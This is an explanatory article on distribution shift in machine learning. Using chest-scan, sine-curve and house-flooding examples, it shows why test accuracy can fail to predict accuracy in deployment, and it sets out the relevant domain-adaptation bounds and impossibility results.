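# Distribution shift between training and deployment, and why test accuracy does not guarantee accuracy on the wider population

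## What a test score measures and what it assumes

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. An algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the correct answers for a large number of example inputs, and people then use the finished model on inputs whose answers they don't know. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and score the model and the data people later use it on. It matters because the usual evidence that a model works is its score on test examples, which nearly always come from the same collection as the examples used to build it.

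Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags a lung disease in chest scans. It gathers 10,000 old scans, each labeled with the correct answer, diseased or healthy. An engineer shuffles the scans and splits them into a training set of 8,000 and a test set of 2,000. An algorithm fits the model to the training set. The engineer then runs the finished model on the test set once and counts how often its answer matches the label. If the count is high enough, the hospital deploys the model, which means running it on scans of new patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

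Three different accuracies are easy to confuse. Suppose the model is right on 99% of the training set and 92% of the test set. The hospital has both of those numbers, but it wants the population accuracy, which is the share of correct answers over all the scans on which anyone will use the model, including scans that no one has taken yet. The hospital cannot compute that number. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that computing a model's true error would require having seen every possible patient.

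If x is a scan, y is its label and f(x) is the model's answer, then test accuracy is the number of test scans with f(x) = y, divided by 2,000. Population accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn from P(x, y), the population distribution, which gives how often each combination of scan and diagnosis occurs. The hospital has 10,000 pairs but does not know P(x, y), so it cannot calculate population accuracy directly.

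### What a random split can and cannot catch

Test sets exist to reveal gaps like the seven points between 99% and 92%. A model with enough adjustable parts can overfit, which means it fits the accidents of its training examples, such as one patient's old scar or a smudge on one image, along with the real signs of the disease. A lookup table that stores all 8,000 training scans with their labels scores 100% in training but cannot classify a new scan. *Generalization*, lecture notes from a Boston University course, shows the same effect in curve fitting. A polynomial with ten coefficients passes exactly through ten noisy points, but a cubic has the smallest error on new points from the same source. A random split exposes overfitting because most accidents of the 8,000 training scans do not recur in the 2,000 test scans.

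The protection weakens as the test set is reused. In a simulation from the same notes, an analyst tries up to 50 variants of a model, scores each on the same six test points and reports the best score so far. Because the data are synthetic, the simulation can also compute each variant's true error on 2,000 fresh points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true error typically stopped falling after about five looks at the test set. The reported error kept falling, and by twenty looks it was lower than any model's true error could be, given the noise in the data. Engineers therefore compare variants on a separate validation set and keep the test set for the end.

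Suppose the engineer has done all this properly, but the hospital's 10,000 scans include nobody under 40. Then neither the training set nor the test set has any patients under 40. If people under 40 will make up a fifth of the patients in deployment, and the model is right on only 60% of them, its population accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60%, or 85.6%, while its test score is still 92%. Reshuffling the scans, or averaging over a hundred different shuffles, will not remove this gap, because every shuffle divides the same 10,000 scans.

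The hospital could also test the model on scans from a second hospital that played no part in building it, which medical researchers call external validation. Dockès and colleagues recommend this but warn that independent datasets can share a bias. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit at every hospital, both sets of scans could include too few of them.

The IID assumption would justify reading the hospital's 92% as an estimate of accuracy on future patients. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that every example in training, test and deployment comes from the same distribution and no example depends on another. Independence can fail unnoticed. If some patients had five scans each and the shuffle spread those scans across both sets, the test set would contain near-copies of training examples and the score would be too high. If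 the assumption does hold, the test score is an unbiased estimate, and with 2,000 scans chance alone would typically put it off by little more than half a percentage point. But "identically distributed" also applies to people outside the collection. Shuffling the collected scans makes the training and test sets similar to each other, but it can't ensure that next year's patients will be similar to them.

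### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and answers y can be written as P(x) P(y|x), the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input, or as P(y) P(x|y), the probability of the answer times the probability of the input given that answer. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other fixed.

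Covariate shift occurs when P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a scan can show no shadow, a faint shadow or a clear one, and a new clinic sends in many more scans with faint shadows than the old collection contained.

| Finding | Diseased, in both | Model's answer | Share of test set | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 2% | healthy | 50% | 20% |
| Faint shadow | 40% | healthy | 20% | 60% |
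| Clear shadow | 95% | diseased | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy | | | 89.5% | 74.6% |

The model's answer for each finding is still the likelier one at the new clinic, and nobody could improve the model without better scans. Its score drops by 15 points because the hard cases have become common. A score can therefore fail to carry over even when the model doesn't need changing. A hospital that knew the new mix in advance could have predicted the 74.6% without one new diagnosis, by weighting the model's accuracy on each finding by that finding's share at the new clinic. This works only if every finding occurs in the test set because, as Dockès and colleagues note, no weighting can turn a dataset of men into one that includes women.

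Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The disease becomes rarer or more common, but diseased lungs still look the same as before, and so do healthy ones. The figures below follow an example in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023), where the model flags 80% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones.

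| Per 100 scans | Test set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 50 | 10 |
| Diseased and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Healthy | 50 | 90 |
| Healthy and flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Share of flagged scans that are diseased | 89% | 47% |

Accuracy rises here, but a flag that used to be right nine times in ten is now wrong more often than not, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that accounts for errors on both classes, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. To see how large such effects get, Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them on test sets with equal numbers in each class, then on samples in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Accuracy changed by as much as 0.18. It changed by as much as 0.41 for networks whose probability scores had first been recalibrated, meaning adjusted to match observed frequencies.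 These are absolute differences, so they include both rises and falls.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the right answer for a given input is different from before. In the shadows example, this would happen if the mix of shadows stayed the same but the medical profession widened its definition of the disease so that most faint shadows counted.

| Finding | Share, in both | Model's answer | Diseased, test set | Diseased, deployment |
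|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 50% | healthy | 2% | 2% |
| Faint shadow | 20% | healthy | 40% | 90% |
| Clear shadow | 30% | diseased | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | | | 89.5% | 79.5% |

Because the scans have not changed, inspecting them cannot reveal the problem. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives an extreme example with a classifier of cats and dogs. If all the labels swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, no one can detect the change without fresh labels. The chapter concludes that learning a reliable classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions relate.

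Whether it is more reasonable to assume that P(x|y) or P(y|x) stays the same depends partly on where the labels come from, even for the same scans. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not have changed. In that case the disease causes the image's appearance, so it is natural to expect P(x|y) to stay the same while the frequency of disease varies. A radiologist's reading of the image would have changed, so P(y|x) is more likely to stay the same, at least until a hospital employs radiologists who judge images differently.

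### Where shifts come from

Selective data collection is probably the most common cause of distribution shift. A 2017 contest asked competitors to predict from CT scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues doubt that the winning model was ready for hospitals. Among other criteria, people in the dataset had to be smokers and free of recent problems such as pneumonia, so a model trained on their scans may confuse pneumonia with cancer. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but struggled to find healthy men of that age, so it asked university students to donate. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but this didn't help detect the disease, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking.

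The kind of shift depends on how the data were selected. Throwing out blurred images changes P(x), while admitting people to a study because they have the disease changes P(y). Castro and colleagues warn that if selection depends on both the image and the diagnosis, the dataset can contain associations between the two that do not exist in the population.

Moving a model to a new place can reduce its accuracy as much as selecting the data can. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on brain scans from a high-resolution research machine, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with ordinary scanners and patients of other ages. Both the images and the mix of tumours differ. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists differences in scanner manufacturer and imaging protocol as a common source of covariate shift.

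Distribution shift can occur over time even when a model is used only where it was developed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, distinguishes slow changes, such as rising life expectancy, from sudden ones, such as the fall in deaths from an infection once effective vaccines arrive.

Sometimes deploying a model causes the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants who wear sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming more creditworthy. This changes both the mix of shoes and what the shoes indicate. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a milder version in medicine, where introducing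 a predictive algorithm may alter how doctors practise, so that their later records follow a different distribution from the training data.

Unlike a loan applicant, who only wants a loan, a spammer wants the filter to fail and will rewrite messages until it does. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, observe that such an adversary can produce any kind of shift, which makes past data a poor guide to future data.

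*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different sources of shift occur together more often than not, and adds that two datasets may differ even when no difference is visible. It is still worth trying to tell the kinds of shift apart, because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) gives the example of corrections that work for scanner differences but fail when the frequency of disease has changed.

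### The history of the terms

Economists addressed part of this problem first, when James Heckman proposed a correction for selectively collected samples in 1974. The term "covariate shift" dates from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Shimodaira had sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, and proved that when the chosen family of models is too simple to contain the truth, it is best, with enough data, to weight each observation by how common its input is in the population relative to the sample. Ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the family does contain the truth. A 2006 workshop led to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, which gave the wider subject its name. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey is unenthusiastic about weighting. If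 a straight line fits curved data badly, weighting lets it fit well in the region that matters, but Storkey counts this as a saving in computation, since a richer model would have fitted everywhere.

The vocabulary remained unsettled after the book. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the field, they found "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and several other terms for roughly the same idea, and definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another. The terminology is not much more consistent now. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* uses "population drift" for covariate shift, while *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* uses "data drift" and divides it into drift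 over time and drift between settings. "Domain shift" means a change of measurement in Storkey's chapter and a change in both P(x) and P(y|x) in Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* (2024).

Label shift is a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed. Raschka mistakenly defines it with P(y|x) fixed, and so does the closing summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, although their formal definition is correct. In the hospital example, the disease became rarer while diseased and healthy lungs looked the same as before, so P(x|y) stayed fixed. P(y|x) did change, and the chance that a flagged patient was ill fell from 89% to 47%.

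## A worked example: a model that fits two crests of a sine curve

A sine curve is a convenient example of a misleading test score, because we can write down the whole population and calculate every error by hand. Let the right answer for each input x be y = sin x, and the population be all inputs over whole periods, each 2π long. An engineer has data from only two neighboring crests. The training set covers x from π/4 to 3π/4, and the test set covers x from 9π/4 to 11π/4. On both crests, y rises from 0.71 to 1 and falls back to 0.71.

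This looks like a stricter test than the random split of the hospital's scans, because the test inputs come from a range of x that the model was not trained on. Testing on scans from a second hospital would be similar.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of three models: square each error, average the squares and take the root.

| Model | Training crest | Test crest | Whole periods |
|---|---|---|---|
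| Always 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.14 |
| Absolute value of sin x | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The constant 0.90 is the average height of a crest, 2√2/π. The average of sin²x on a crest is 1/2 + 1/π, or 0.8183. Subtracting the square of the average height, 0.8106, leaves a mean squared error of 0.0077, so the root-mean-square error on the crests is 0.09. Over a whole period, sin x averages 0 and sin²x averages 1/2, so a constant c has a mean squared error of 1/2 + c². For c = 0.90 this is 1.31, and its square root is 1.14. The function |sin x| matches the curve where it is positive and is off by twice the curve's height where it is negative, so its mean squared error over the period is ½ × 4 × ½ = 1.

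A model that always answers 0 is poor, but over whole periods it is more accurate than the other two. An engineer choosing among the three by test score would reject it first.

The same thing happens if the task is to predict whether the curve is above zero. A model that always outputs "yes" scores 100% on both crests but 50% on the population, the same as random guessing.

### Why this is not overfitting

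An overfitted model has a low error on its training set and a higher error on its test set. Here the two errors are identical. The constant has one adjustable number and |sin x| has none, so neither could have memorized quirks of the training data, which also contain no noise.

More data fixes overfitting but not this fault. *Basics of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Shiu, reproduces an experiment in which Pankaj Mehta and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree ten to noisy points with x between 0 and 1. With 100 points, it overfitted and predicted worse than simpler polynomials, even when a polynomial of degree ten had generated the data. With 10,000 points, it predicted best across the whole range and slightly past it, to about 1.05, but its predictions quickly became inaccurate beyond that.

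In the sine example, training on a million more points from the crests would bring the constant to 0.9003, but its error over whole periods would still be 1.14. Pooling the points from both crests and splitting them at random into training and test sets would change nothing either, because both crests have the same shape.

A single point from a trough exposes the problem. At x = 3π/2 the curve is at −1, so the constant is off by 1.90 and |sin x| by 2. The engineer would not need to know where to look, because a random draw from whole periods lands below zero half the time, and ten draws have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing the negative half. The best constant for the whole wave is 0, but its error is still 0.71, so the engineer needs a different kind of model to do better.

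### Rival functions that agree on the data

Suppose the engineer has narrowed the choice to sin x and |sin x|. The two functions are equal at every input collected so far, so they have the same training error, test error and any other statistic computed from these data. Countless other functions also pass through both crests but take different values between them.

Knowing where the numbers came from could settle the matter. The voltage of an alternating current follows sin x. A rectifier, a circuit that flips the negative half of each wave, turns it into |sin x|. Readings from the crests are the same with or without a rectifier, so the engineer has to find out whether there is one. The engineer can't choose sin x just because it is simpler than |sin x|, since the constant is simpler still and |sin x| is correct if the circuit has a rectifier.

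Rival functions that agree only approximately raise a similar problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x with the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. The two differ by less than 1.1% between −π and π, but at 3π the polynomial is about 800, while sin x is zero.

They also prove a limit on how reliably data from inside the training range can identify the true function. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a root-mean-square gap of ε on that range, and there are n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Then no method can guarantee picking the true function with a probability above Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If ε is 0.001 and σ is 0.1, the limit is 52% for 100 observations and almost 100% for a million, so more data helps if there is any gap at all.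 But sin x and |sin x| are identical on the crests, so the gap is zero and the limit is 50% however many observations the engineer collects there.

In simulations, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between periodic and polynomial descriptions of a sine. Cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the training data and scores each candidate on it. It picked the periodic description in 81.3% of 300 trials. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the training range picked it every time. This check is easy and useful, but it works only when the candidates' predictions diverge soon after the training range ends. In this section's example, the training crest ends at 3π/4, and sin x and |sin x| stay equal until π, so a narrow strip past the crest would not have distinguished them.

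### When the new inputs look the same as the old ones

So far, the engineer could have gotten some warning by looking at the inputs. The training inputs run from about 0.8 to 2.4, and the bottom of the first trough is outside that range, at 4.7. This check is crude, because the test crest, from 7.1 to 8.6, is also outside the range and both models do well there.

Now suppose the engineer had recorded each input only as d, its distance from the nearest turning point, which could be the top of a crest or the bottom of a trough. Similarly, someone logging the depth of a harbor might record the hours to the nearest turn of the tide but forget to note whether it was high or low water. On both crests, d runs from 0 to π/4 and the right answer is cos d. In a trough of the same width, from 5π/4 to 7π/4, d has the same range and distribution, but the right answer is −cos d.

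This is pure concept shift. A model that answers cos d makes no error on either crest but has a root-mean-square error of 1.81 in the trough. The accuracy of the model that always answers yes drops from 100% to 0%. As with the swapped cat and dog labels, only new correct answers can reveal the change, though here one from a trough would be enough.

Retraining on crests and troughs together would not help much. Each value of d would then be paired with cos d half the time and −cos d the other half, so no yes-or-no rule based on d could be right more than 50% of the time. The engineer has to go back and record whether it was high or low water.

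### What neural networks do beyond their data

The models above are formulas picked by hand. In practice the engineer would probably train a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. What a network predicts outside the range of its training data depends a good deal on that function.

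The most common activation, ReLU, returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on various curves. Soon after leaving the training range, the predictions followed nearly straight lines, which accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The networks therefore failed on cosine and quadratic targets outside that range. They did well on linear targets, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin.

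This gives the second crest some value as a test. A network that continued in a straight line from 3π/4, with the curve's slope at that point, would predict about −3.2 at the top of the test crest, where the right answer is 1, and the engineer would notice. However, the test doesn't rule out the constant or |sin x|.

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that a ReLU network of any fixed size eventually follows a straight line and that a network with the S-shaped activation tanh eventually levels off at a constant, so neither can repeat a wave forever. The paper proposes a new activation called Snake, x + sin²x, which builds repetition into the network. It was tested on 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, none of them taken between midnight and 8 a.m. For a time twenty days after the last reading,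 the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39°C. The Snake network's predictions stayed within the normal range and put the daily low at about 4 a.m., a time of day for which it had no data.

Body temperature does follow a daily cycle. The same paper applied Snake to the Wilshire 5000, an index of US shares, using training data up to January 2020. Snake had the lowest error of nine methods on the test months, February to May 2020. Its longer-range forecast was a recession lasting until about early 2022, but US shares climbed to record highs in 2021.

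A network can fail outside its training range even when its training data includes troughs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on three complete waves of sin x, from −3π to 3π. It still failed beyond that range. They then studied the problem more closely by having a transformer add two repeating strings of digits. It was right on 94.7% of cases like those in training, but on only 22.6% when the repeating patterns had lengths outside the training range. Packing the training examples more densely into a narrower range left that figure at 22.7%. Increasing the number of layers from three to seven raised it only to 32.7%.

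Changing the form of the input can matter far more. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on a sine between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the curve's average height inside that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x in place of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. This is less impressive than it sounds, since sin x is itself the answer. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

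Pretraining can supply the assumption too. TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on a large collection of time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it also continued those as a sine.

There is some evidence that a network can continue a wave with less of a hint. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary network that received each input as a string of binary digits. It was trained on the first 70% of a range containing 24 waves, or about 17 complete waves, and it continued sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves through the remaining 30%. When the whole range held 17 waves, the results were much worse and varied widely from run to run. The paper proposes no mechanism, but binary digits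 switch between 0 and 1 at regular intervals as x grows, so this encoding also has some repetition built in. The network also had far more to go on, with about 17 complete waves of training data rather than the top of one.

### Where the example misleads

The sine example exaggerates how much accuracy a model is likely to lose. Three quarters of the population lies outside the stretches the engineer sampled, whereas most deployed models get many familiar inputs. If 90% of inputs came from crests and 10% from troughs, a model that always answers "yes" would still be right 90% of the time. Test scores also tend to be more informative than in this example. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many models on satellite, wildlife and other images, and finds that accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data.

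A case with real images shows a more typical loss. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumors in tissue images from three hospitals and measured how often it ranked a random tumor image above a random healthy one. Guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.998 on images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from another hospital that stained its tissue differently. Converting all the images to a common stain raised the lower score to 0.984. That conversion relied on the physics of how dyes absorb light, but a cruder standardization of each image's colors worked equally well, so a model may need fairly little prior knowledge.

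The example also has only one input, so it is easy to see which values the data doesn't cover. With thousands of pixels, the gaps are harder to see because they can be missing combinations of familiar things. Xu and colleagues mention a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. It may include plenty of photographs of grass, but none of a camel on grass.

Networks with many inputs may also behave more predictably on unfamiliar data than the one-dimensional results suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually drifted toward the constant answer that would minimize training error if the model ignored its input. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the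 later layers, so that the fixed parts of the network dominate the output. Exceptions included images altered to fool the network.

For the crest data, the best constant under squared error is 0.90, the first model in the table. For a classifier, the best constant is the frequency of each answer in the training set. That prediction is usually noncommittal, so an engineer could treat the drift as a sign of trouble. This would not work for the yes-or-no version of the sine task, because every training answer is yes and the best constant is therefore yes with complete confidence.

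## What learning theory guarantees and what it rules out

A test score does come with a mathematical guarantee. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose a model is right on a share a of n independent test cases, and its true accuracy on the distribution behind those cases is A. For any margin t,

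P(|a − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 cases, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability. For the hospital's 2,000 scans, the margin is 3.0 points. Halving a margin requires four times as many cases.

The inequality holds for any model, however complicated, and any population size, provided the engineer fixes the model before drawing the test cases. If the engineer fixes 1,000 models in advance, scores them all on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin must cover all 1,000 at once, which makes it 2.3 points.

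But A is the accuracy on the distribution the test cases came from. Testing the model that always answers "yes" on ten thousand points from the second crest of the sine curve would establish that it is right at least 98.6% of the time on such crests, although it is right only half the time over whole periods.

### A bound on deployment error

A guarantee about deployment has to allow for the difference between the deployment data and the collected data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for yes-or-no tasks. It concerns a hypothesis class H, which is the set of rules that the learning algorithm can choose from, such as all rules of the form "yes above some cutoff". For every rule h in H,

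deployment error of h ≤ source error of h + ½Δ + λ

The source is the distribution behind the collected data, so the source error is what an ordinary test set measures.

Δ is a distance between the source inputs and the deployment inputs. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs. Δ is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of rules in H.

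λ is the joint error. Every rule in H has a source error and a deployment error, and λ is the smallest sum of the two that any single rule achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a deployment case, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree in deployment. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½Δ. In the source, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

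In the yes-or-no version of the sine task, suppose H contains only "always yes" and "always no". These two rules disagree on every input, so Δ is 0. "Always yes" has a source error of 0 and a deployment error of 50%, and the other rule is worse, so λ is 50%. The bound for "always yes" is therefore 50%, which equals its actual deployment error. If we add the correct rule, "yes where sin x is positive", to H, λ falls to 0. But the new rule agrees with "always yes" everywhere on the crests and disagrees with it on half the population, so ½Δ rises to 50%. The bound is still 50%, but the engineer is better off because unlabeled inputs are enough to measure Δ.

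To estimate Δ, an engineer can label each source input 0 and each deployment input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. Strictly, this classifier has to come from the set of disagreements between pairs of rules in H, but finding the best one is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so engineers use an approximation. The estimate also has a sampling error, which adds 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound, where m is the number of unlabeled inputs from each distribution, v is the VC dimension of H (the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible way), and δ is the accepted chance of failure. A linear rule on nine inputs has v = 10. With δ = 0.05, the extra term is 20 percentage points for 100,000 inputs from each distribution and 2.3 points for ten million.

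As Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, λ cannot generally be estimated without deployment labels, so collecting more unlabeled data does not provide it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected λ to be small in the applications they had in mind. Email users, for example, receive different mail but mostly agree on what counts as spam. That seems reasonable for spam, but it relies on a judgment about email users that the engineer has not checked by measurement.

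The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If H includes cutoffs on x, the two crests are the maximum distance apart, because a cutoff between them separates every input. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even though the classifier that always answers "yes" makes no mistakes on either crest.

### Similar inputs, opposite answers

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that Δ and λ matter even for algorithms that study the deployment inputs before choosing a rule, rather than fitting only the source data. They asked which combinations of small Δ, small λ and covariate shift (the assumption that the right answer for each input stays the same) guarantee that learning can succeed.

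Their Example 6 alternates source and deployment points along a line, like odd and even house numbers along a street. Suppose a street has 1,000 odd-numbered houses, from 1 to 1999, and 1,000 even-numbered houses, from 2 to 2000, on the side next to a river. An insurer surveys the odd side, where no house floods, and wants to predict floods on the even side, where every house floods. It considers only rules of the form "houses numbered above t flood".

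The insurer picks a cutoff of 1999 or higher and makes no errors on the odd side. In any stretch of the street, the numbers of odd and even houses differ by at most one, so ½Δ is only 0.1%. Covariate shift holds too, because no house number occurs on both sides, so none has two different answers. But the insurer's rule is wrong about at least 999 of the 1,000 even houses, and this failure is reflected only in λ, which is 99.9%.

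Giving the insurer's survey a tiny chance of including any even houses would not solve the problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that one can give every deployment input some tiny probability in the source without changing the result, since a sample of ordinary size would almost never include one.

Including rules about odd and even numbers in H would help more, because Δ would then be as large as possible and the insurer would have a warning. However, Δ measures only differences that rules in H can express, so the insurer would have to think of parity first.

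### Two worlds with the same data

The street example shows that one particular rule can fail. To show that every algorithm can fail, the proof compares two versions of the street, world A, where every even house floods, and world B, where none does. The survey of the odd side and the list of even house numbers are the same in both worlds.

Any algorithm that sees only the survey and the list therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Whatever it predicts for an even house is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on the even houses in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. An algorithm that flips coins does no better, because its average error rates also add up to 100%. Surveying the odd houses a thousand times or using a larger model would not help either.

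The second of the paper's two theorems shows that assuming covariate shift and a small Δ is not enough to guarantee low error in deployment. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labeling of the deployment inputs gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

The same conclusion holds for covariate shift and a small λ, by the first theorem. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the right answer is yes below 85, no from 85 to 95 and yes above 95. All deployment inputs lie above 95. Every available rule answers yes below some cutoff and no above it. A cutoff of 85 fits the source best, with an error of 5%. A standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source data to resemble the deployment inputs. An engineer who does this will use only the source data above 95 and choose a rule that answers yes to everything. The table shows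 the deployment error of each approach in two worlds.

| Rule | World A: deployment answers all yes | World B: deployment answers all no |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 85, no weighting | 100% | 0% |
| Yes to everything, after weighting | 0% | 100% |

λ is only 10% in world A and 5% in world B. World B seems to break covariate shift, because source inputs above 95 have the answer yes. The proof avoids this by placing source and deployment points alternately above 95, like the houses on the street, so that no input occurs in both.

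The earlier bound guarantees a low deployment error when Δ and λ are both small. Assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing to that guarantee, and covariate shift is not enough if either Δ or λ is large. In the example of shadows on chest scans, covariate shift alone was enough for the hospital to predict its 74.6% accuracy, because there were only three possible findings and the test set contained many scans with each. When the possible inputs greatly outnumber the samples, as they do with whole images, an exact input from deployment is unlikely to have occurred in the source sample, so knowing that its answer would have been the same there does not help.

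Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and deployment are related and with a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for deployment. They also found settings in which most of that sample can be unlabeled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

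These are all worst-case results, and they don't imply that models usually fail in new places. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that adapting to a new domain clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines. An insurer who knew about the river would consider world B unlikely, but that knowledge comes from a map. The survey alone supports both predictions equally well. The researchers want assumptions that an expert in the field could judge, and their impression was that very few of those in use qualified.

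### Estimating accuracy without labels

The two streets also rule out a general method for estimating how accurate an existing rule will be in deployment. The rule "no house floods" has an accuracy of 0% in world A and 100% in world B. Any estimate based on the survey and the house numbers is the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

Suppose an engineer knows perfectly both the source distribution of inputs and answers and the deployment distribution of inputs. Proposition 1 of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that, for an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge and any assumptions about the shift determine deployment accuracy if and only if they determine P(y|x) in deployment. This is because, if a method gave the accuracy of every classifier, the engineer could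 flip a classifier's answers in one small region, see whether its accuracy rose or fell, and so learn the right answers there. Estimating accuracy in general is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

Their Corollary 1 is that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. The earlier label-shift example shows how this can happen. The model flagged 45 of 100 test scans, 40 of them correctly, and missed 10 diseased patients. Suppose the hospital now notices that the model flags only 17% of new scans. The hospital has no new diagnoses and uses only the flags as input to its accuracy estimate.

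| Estimate for deployment | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 83% |
| Share of flagged scans that are diseased | 47% | 89% |

Under label shift, the disease has become rarer and many flags are false alarms. Under covariate shift, fewer patients are flagged, but a flagged patient is as likely to have the disease as before. Both explanations fit all the data the hospital has. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and show that the two assumptions yield different errors for any classifier. They propose an estimator that does well on many benchmarks, but acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. The hospital could find out which shift occurred from a few labels. Among 20 flagged patients, doctors should find about 9 with the disease under label shift and about 18 under covariate shift.

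A model might give several possible answers instead of one to reduce the risk of missing the right one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out what this requires in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They studied prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels, and required that the list include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class separately. A list of all the labels always meets this requirement but is useless, so the aim is to keep the lists short.

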